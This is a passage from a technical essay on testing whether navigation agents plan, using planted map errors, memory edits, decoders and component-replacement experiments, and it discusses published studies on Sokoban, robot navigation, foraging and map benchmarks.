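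In a version of the question that gave the models the room names and doorways but no objects, image or history, they repeated their original choice in 60% and 62% of cases, far more often than chance. In another version, which gave every room the same uninformative name, they repeated it in 65% and 73% of cases, compared with 75% and 77% for the unchanged question. The names were often enough to reproduce the choice, but so were the objects and layout. The models seem to draw on both what they explored and what they already associate with a type of room, and a misleading name can outweigh the evidence from exploration.

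Following a false name can be reasonable, because the agents saw only part of each building and a room labelled as a kitchen may well have a stove that the agent missed. It also counts as using the map, since the name was an entry in the map. The swap shows which entry the model relied on, which deleting the whole map could not have done. Asking the models for their reasons would have been less reliable, because with the stored map, between 23% and 40% of the checkable claims in their explanations did not match what they had seen.

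In the experiment, the agents chose a destination but did not have to find a route to it. One of the four criteria, how easily people can reach a room, does depend on the layout because it is determined by the number of doorways between rooms. A tester could add a false doorway to the stored list that makes a remote room the easiest to reach, without changing the room's name or contents. A model that works out access from the stored connections should then favour that room more often, while a model that chooses by name or visible hazards should not change its answer.

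## Separating planning from recall and from map errors

A planted error can test planning as well as reliance on a map if it changes which route is best. Suppose an agent has explored two routes from a start to a goal. The short route is 10 metres long and passes through a doorway after 6 metres. The other is 16 metres long and leaves the start in a different direction. The agent cannot see the doorway from the start, and the only way from the doorway to the longer route is back through the start. While the doorway is open and the agent's memory is correct, almost any agent could take the short route and score an SPL of 1.

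### When memory and the building disagree

The tester now edits the memory to mark the doorway as closed, but leaves the real doorway open. An agent that plans should take the longer route and score an SPL of 10/16, or 0.625. A reactive agent doesn't consult its memory of the doorway, so it walks 10 metres and scores 1. The planner scores lower because it reasons correctly from a false belief, so the tester has to look at the route itself. Scoring both agents against the best route on the false map wouldn't help, because both would get the maximum SPL of 1.

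In another trial, the tester closes the doorway and the memory correctly records it as closed. The shortest path is now 16 metres. The planner takes it and scores 1. An agent that follows a stored route through the doorway walks 6 metres along it, walks 6 metres back, and then takes the 16-metre path. It covers 28 metres and scores 16/28, or 0.57. The table gives the predictions for the four explanations and for an agent that checks its map only one step ahead.

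| Explanation | Doorway open, memory says closed | Doorway closed, memory says closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive rule | 10 m, SPL 1 | At least 28 m, SPL at most 0.57 |
| Policy stored in the weights | 10 m, SPL 1 | At least 28 m, SPL at most 0.57, and may never arrive |
| Route memory | 10 m, SPL 1 | 28 m, SPL 0.57 |
| Planning with a map | 16 m, SPL 0.625 | 16 m, SPL 1 |
| Map checked one step ahead | 28 m, SPL 0.36 | 28 m, SPL 0.57 |

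The memory is the same in both trials, so an agent that relies on it should walk the same path in both, while an agent that ignores it should change its path when the building changes. The agent that checks one step ahead does use its map, but it walks to the doorway before turning back, whereas a planner never starts down the short route. The direction of the first few steps is therefore more informative than the final score.

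These predictions depend on three assumptions. The policy stored in the weights must come from training in this building with the doorway open. The route follower must find the longer route as soon as it returns to the start. Its stored sequence must be separate from the entry for the doorway, because an edit that damaged the sequence could make the route follower search at random.

If the doorway closes without the agent's knowledge, a planner walks the same 28 metres as a route follower. The tester must therefore confirm that the agent's memory includes the closure before treating the wasted 12 metres as a failure to plan.

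The 16-metre walk is not conclusive either, because the agent might only have learned to avoid any doorway that its memory marks as closed. Adding a third route, 22 metres long, would help to rule this out. An agent that only avoids the doorway has no reason to prefer 16 metres to 22, while a planner should nearly always choose 16. The tester could also leave the doorway open in memory and change the stored length of the short route. A planner should still take that route at 14 metres but switch to the 16-metre route at 18. As a control, closing a doorway that is on neither route should change nothing.

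### Changing the route that a Sokoban agent intends to take

The closest published experiment to the falsely closed doorway uses the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning and had no built-in component for predicting the effects of its actions. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on those evaluations.

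The board has 8 by 8 squares, and each of the network's three memory layers has the same grid shape, with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates its memory three times before each move. For each square, Bush and colleagues trained linear decoders on the memory to predict whether the agent would step onto it later in the game and, if so, from which direction. Other decoders predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. All of them did far better than decoders given only the board, so the memory held information about the agent's future moves that those decoders could not easily extract from the board.

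To change these intentions, the researchers added a decoder's weights for an outcome $k$, such as "never steps here", to the memory of the square at $(x,y)$:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk a short way or a long way, and rotated and reflected them to make 200. Without an edit, the agent took the short way. The edit marked squares on the short way as "never" and gave a direction for the first square of the long way. A similar set of 200 levels offered a short and a long way to push a box. The table compares how often the agent solved the level by the long way after this edit and after edits of about the same size that used random weights.

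| Edited layer | Agent's path: decoder's weights (%) | Agent's path: random weights (%) | Box's path: decoder's weights (%) | Box's path: random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

For the agent's own path, the random control edits produced the predicted route about three times in ten, with wide variation between the five sets of random weights. Disturbing the memory can therefore sometimes produce that route by accident. Edits using the decoder's weights produced it much more reliably, which is strong evidence that the decoded intentions guide the agent's actions.

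However, the edit changed the intention directly. It was like making someone believe they won't use a door, whereas the doorway test makes them believe the door is locked and leaves them to work out the consequences. Bush and colleagues rely on other evidence to show that the agent evaluates its plans. In some examples, the decoded plan first followed an infeasible route and then changed to a longer one that worked. When they made the agent stand still for five steps, giving it 15 extra memory updates, the plans in its memory predicted what it later did more accurately. This extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at around the stage of training when the decoders began to work well.

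The result shows that a network can learn something like planning without a planning component, at least in a small world. But the agent sees the whole board at every step, so it doesn't have to remember a map. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. For a navigation agent, the equivalent edit would change the remembered state of a doorway that is out of sight, so the agent's senses could not immediately correct it.

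### Future positions in a robot's memory

Decoding revealed little sign of a planned route in the blind agent's memory. Janny and colleagues looked for one in their wheeled robot's memory. Using 500,000 simulated trips, they trained decoders to predict the robot's next 20 positions, covering about six seconds, from its hidden state at one moment. A linear decoder had an average error of 0.77 metres in unfamiliar buildings. They consider this low for a robot that could travel at up to 1 metre per second, and take it as evidence of a short-to-medium-range plan, because predicting future positions requires knowing something about future actions.

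Another decoder had an error of only 0.44 metres, but it was given part of the answer, because its inputs included the goal and the action the robot took just before each predicted moment. The linear decoder did not have this help, but it could still predict well without the robot having a plan. A robot moving quickly down a corridor will probably be further down it a few seconds later, and its memory contains its speed and the direction of the goal. A fairer baseline would predict the path from the robot's current speed, its goal and the obstacles nearby. The most informative moments are just before a turn that the robot cannot yet see any reason to make.

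The network's value estimate, its prediction of future reward, gives a different kind of evidence. Janny and colleagues tracked it during one trip in a crowded building. The robot headed for a door that people were blocking, then turned south, and the estimate fell. When the robot tried to get past some glass panels, the estimate became negative. When it gave up and turned back, the estimate rose sharply, although the robot was still far from the goal. The robot then reached the goal through another door.

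Janny and colleagues conclude that the robot has some idea of where it stands in a plan made up of alternative paths. The sharp rise in the estimate suggests that the network had detected a better option than trying the panels again. But they interpreted a single trip afterwards, and the robot does not use the estimate to choose its actions. The estimate could also have risen because the robot had already turned away from an obstacle, whatever made it turn. The evidence would be stronger if the estimate fell as soon as the robot learned of a distant closure, before its path changed.

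They also compared the robot's decisions with those of an expert program that searched a complete floor plan of the building. The program assigned a cost to each position and action, based mainly on the travel time remaining, with smaller terms for direction and speed and a large penalty for collisions. The measure of each decision was the change in cost,

$$M(t) = C(p_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - C(p_t, a_t)$$

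where $p_t$ is the robot's state (its position and speed) and $a_t$ is its action. A decision that brings the robot closer to the goal in travel time should lower the cost. Over 60 trips, the robot's choices agreed well with the expert's near doors and other bottlenecks. They agreed poorly in narrow passages and on one trip where the walkable route was much longer than the straight line. The robot failed that trip every time, and Janny and colleagues blame poor long-range planning.

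Some of the disagreement could come from missing knowledge, since only the expert had the whole floor plan. Agreement near doors isn't strong evidence of planning, because a robot can steer through a door it sees without comparing routes.

In one example of what Janny and colleagues call "tunnel vision", the robot turned into an area that was visibly closed off from where it started. This failure is harder to excuse than the others because a person could have ruled out that path without a map. Janny and colleagues report that they found no evidence of correct long-range plans. They could decode the layout of a 3-by-3-metre square around the robot from its memory, but a long-range plan needs information about places much farther away, which they did not test with that decoder.

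### Foraging and the habit of going home

An agent that must find food for thousands of steps has more reason to plan than one making a single trip. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) trained recurrent networks to survive in a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and food patches run out and slowly refill. Each episode has a different layout.

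The agents first explored in loops around their starting point, then moved more directly between places they had already found. They preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more food, and avoided those where they had met more predators. These preferences show that the agents remember more than the last few moments, but they could come from choosing a patch and heading towards it, without comparing routes.

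The evidence for planning came from linear decoders that predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance, up to 50 to 100 steps into both the past and the future. A single decoder worked across many layouts. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in an account under the same title for Harvard's Kempner Institute, call this a strong indicator of planning. They also point out that an agent moving towards food might be planning its route, deciding from moment to moment, or following a simple rule, and that it is hard to tell which from behaviour alone.

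Their decoders may not distinguish them either. The agents periodically returned to their starting point. Suppose one is now 30 squares east of it. A decoder that knows only this position can predict that the agent will probably be farther west in 100 steps. This prediction would beat the study's baseline, which uses the average displacement, even if the agent had no plan.

Another result fits this explanation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained the network to predict its own position relative to the start, and without this objective their decoders predicted the agent's future no better than chance. Decoding the future therefore depended on training the agent to track its present position. A better baseline would be a decoder given the true current position, heading and location of the start. If a decoder reading the agent's memory predicted more accurately than this baseline, especially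 just before the agent broke its usual pattern, the case for planning would be stronger.

The study also found that agents without recurrent memory did much worse than agents with it. This shows that some kind of memory matters, as erasing a robot's memory did. But nobody edited a remembered food patch or path to see whether the agent changed its route, the way Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban agent's intended moves.

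### Dividing the blame between map and planner

When an agent with an explicit map takes a poor route, the fault may lie in the map, the planner, or both. In a simulator, a tester can replace the agent's map with the true one, replace its planner with an exact shortest-path search, or do both. The scores below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| | Agent's own planner | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|
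| Agent's own map | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| True map | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The agent falls 0.40 short of a perfect SPL. If the tester first replaces the agent's map with the true one, the score rises by 0.05, and replacing the planner then adds 0.35, so the planner appears responsible for seven-eighths of the shortfall. If the tester replaces the planner first, the score rises by 0.20, and the true map then adds another 0.20, so the planner and the map appear to account for half each.

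The order matters because the two faults interact. The agent's own planner wastes most of what the true map offers, while an exact planner can use all of it. The improvement from replacing both is 0.15 larger than the sum of the separate improvements:

$$(1.00-0.60) - \big[(0.65-0.60)+(0.80-0.60)\big] = 0.15$$

One solution is to average over the two orders, which assigns 0.125 to the map and 0.275 to the planner. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it is used to divide winnings fairly among players. Janny and colleagues used it to compare their robot's inputs instead of its components, and found that the robot relied heavily on its wheel and depth sensors and much less on its camera. The average hides the interaction between the map and the planner, so the tester should report all four scores.

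An exact planner doesn't always improve the result. *Learning to Navigate with Minimal Parameters* (2026) tested a system that reached 58.4% of its goals with an SPL of 52.0. When A* planned on the system's own map in place of the learned components, success fell to 21.8% and SPL to 21.6. Both success rates come from 101 episodes, or 59 successes against 22. When A* reached the goal, its path was almost as short as possible (the ratio of SPL to success rate was 0.99), so its low SPL came from the episodes it failed.

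A likely reason is that A* treats every entry in the map as true, so one wrong square can send it into a wall or make the only way through look blocked. The system's learned route generator trained on random samples from an uncertain map and may have learned to allow for such errors. In the invented table, replacing the planner would then lower the score, and the planner's share of the blame would be negative. Two more runs with the true map, one for each planner, would show whether A* failed because of map errors.

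*How To Not Train Your Dragon* (2023) replaced the inputs of an object-searching agent with true values, one after another. Giving the agent its true position raised the success rate from 57.6% to 69.3% and SPL from 34.0 to 40.5. The ratio of SPL to success rate hardly changed, so the agent mostly gained by reaching more objects rather than by taking more direct routes. With the true position, true object labels and a true record of the objects in explored areas, SPL was 56.3. An oracle that also knew the floor plan and the object's location had an SPL of 100.

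All these versions used the same method to plan their paths, so a better shortest-path search cannot explain the remaining 43.7 points. The agent still had to find the object, whereas the oracle knew where it was. *Object Goal Navigation using Goal-Oriented Semantic Exploration* (2020) similarly reports that, even with true labels, the agent failed mainly because it had not found its target. Giving the agent a complete true map would therefore exaggerate the harm from map errors, because it would also show the agent places it had not explored. To measure the effect of map errors alone, the tester should correct only the part of the map that the agent has explored.

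Other replacements separate the causes less cleanly. *FOM-Nav* (2025) replaced its own path planner with the simulator's, which searches the true floor plan. The simulator's planner gave the best success rate, while the original planner had a comparable SPL. But this replacement changes both the map and the search, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes to the errors. *MOPA* (2023) instead compares agents that use the simulator's own object map, a map built from true labels, or a map built from predicted labels, so that the detector's mistakes do not obscure problems in exploration and navigation.

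Some apparent planning failures are failures to recognise the target. *Learning to Map for Active Semantic Goal Navigation* (2021) tested two aids separately: the simulator's shortest paths to the waypoints the agent chose, and a signal that stopped the agent when it reached the target. The stop signal improved performance more, especially as measured by success weighted by path length (SPL), because without it the agent often reached the object, didn't recognise it and walked on.

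A learned planner may use even a true map poorly. In *MultiON* (2020), agents with a true map looked for several objects in a fixed order. They did significantly better when the map showed only the current target than when it showed all the targets. Both maps were correct, so a low score with a true map can reflect difficulty in reading the map. A perfect map may also differ from the imperfect maps an agent built and used in training, and retraining the agent with the true map would change the planner being tested.

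This method doesn't apply directly to an implicit map. A recurrent agent holds the layout in its hidden state, and the same trained network updates that state and chooses actions from it, so there is no separate planner to replace. A tester could decode a floor plan from the memory and let an exact program search it. If the program found much better routes than the agent, the agent was failing to use information in its memory. If the program did worse, the decoder might have lost information, or the program might have relied too heavily on an imperfect floor plan.

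Outside a simulator, there may be no true map to substitute. *MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead checks an agent's answers for contradictions, such as placing A east of B, B east of C, and C east of A. This can reveal a faulty spatial belief even when the agent reaches its goal by luck or repeated attempts.

### Changing the world after exploration

When a building changes, an agent with a map has to notice the change and update its memory before it can plan a new route, and either step can fail. *MapShift* (Sinha, 2026) argues that existing evaluations can confuse three abilities: remembering the explored world, updating that memory after a change, and planning with the result. The Theory of Space benchmark, from researchers at Stanford, draws a similar distinction by testing whether an agent can build, revise and use its beliefs about a set of rooms.

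In *MapShift*, an agent first explores a world without any task reward. It doesn't yet know the task, so it cannot store the route it will later need. The benchmark then changes one aspect of the world: its distances, its layout of connections, how movement works, or the meaning of its objects and places. Afterwards the agent has to plan, answer questions and adapt. Each changed world has an unchanged counterpart for comparison.

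The advantage of updating beliefs was 0.102 in the unchanged world, 0.304 after changes of layout and 0.724 after changes of meaning. A test in the unchanged world would thus have underestimated the advantage by a factor of about three for changes of layout and seven for changes of meaning. In some of the planning tasks, the change also reversed the ranking of the methods, so an agent could look like the better planner in the world it explored and the worse one after a change such as a closed door.

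These figures come from a deterministic diagnostic rather than trained agents, so they do not measure how well any existing navigation agent updates its beliefs or plans. They show that the benchmark can detect a difference in belief updating that ordinary tests largely miss.

A tester could separate updating from planning by letting a trained agent see the closed doorway, then inspecting its map before giving it a goal. If the map still shows the doorway as open, the agent has failed to update it. If the map is right and the agent still heads for the doorway, the fault is in planning or in how the planner reads the map. If the map is implicit, the tester has to inspect it using a decoder, which makes the result less certain.

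### When a planner should outperform simpler rules

Even an agent known to plan may gain nothing from planning in a badly chosen test. *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) compares hand-built strategies in a grid world where an agent has to walk from home to food every day. The agent sees only the neighbouring squares and estimates its position by adding up its own moves. Moves occasionally go wrong, so the estimate drifts. The barriers also change overnight. At a change rate of 0.1, about 10% of them disappear and a similar number appear elsewhere.

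A simple agent mixes random moves with moves toward the food, which it can smell. More sophisticated agents remember what they found on previous days, build a map from these memories and plan a path across it. When a barrier blocks the path, they update the map and plan again. In the larger and harder worlds, the best of these agents needed less than a twentieth as many steps as simpler agents. The advantage grew with the distance to the food and the proportion of barriers, as long as the world didn't change too quickly and the agent's estimate of its position was accurate enough.

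Planning all the time also worked badly. The agent doesn't know where the food is on the first day or after the food moves, so it has to search. Madani and colleagues found that a robust agent needs to switch between several strategies. A navigation agent might likewise plan only on trips where it knows enough, so averaging those trips with its first searches could hide the planning.

The programs of Madani and colleagues could serve as reference points for trained agents. Before testing an agent, the tester could run a simple rule and a known planner in the same worlds, with the same senses and errors. If the two score about the same, the tester cannot tell from a trained agent's score which of them it resembles. An agent is therefore worth testing only in worlds where the planner does much better, and on trips where the rule and the planner would take different first steps.
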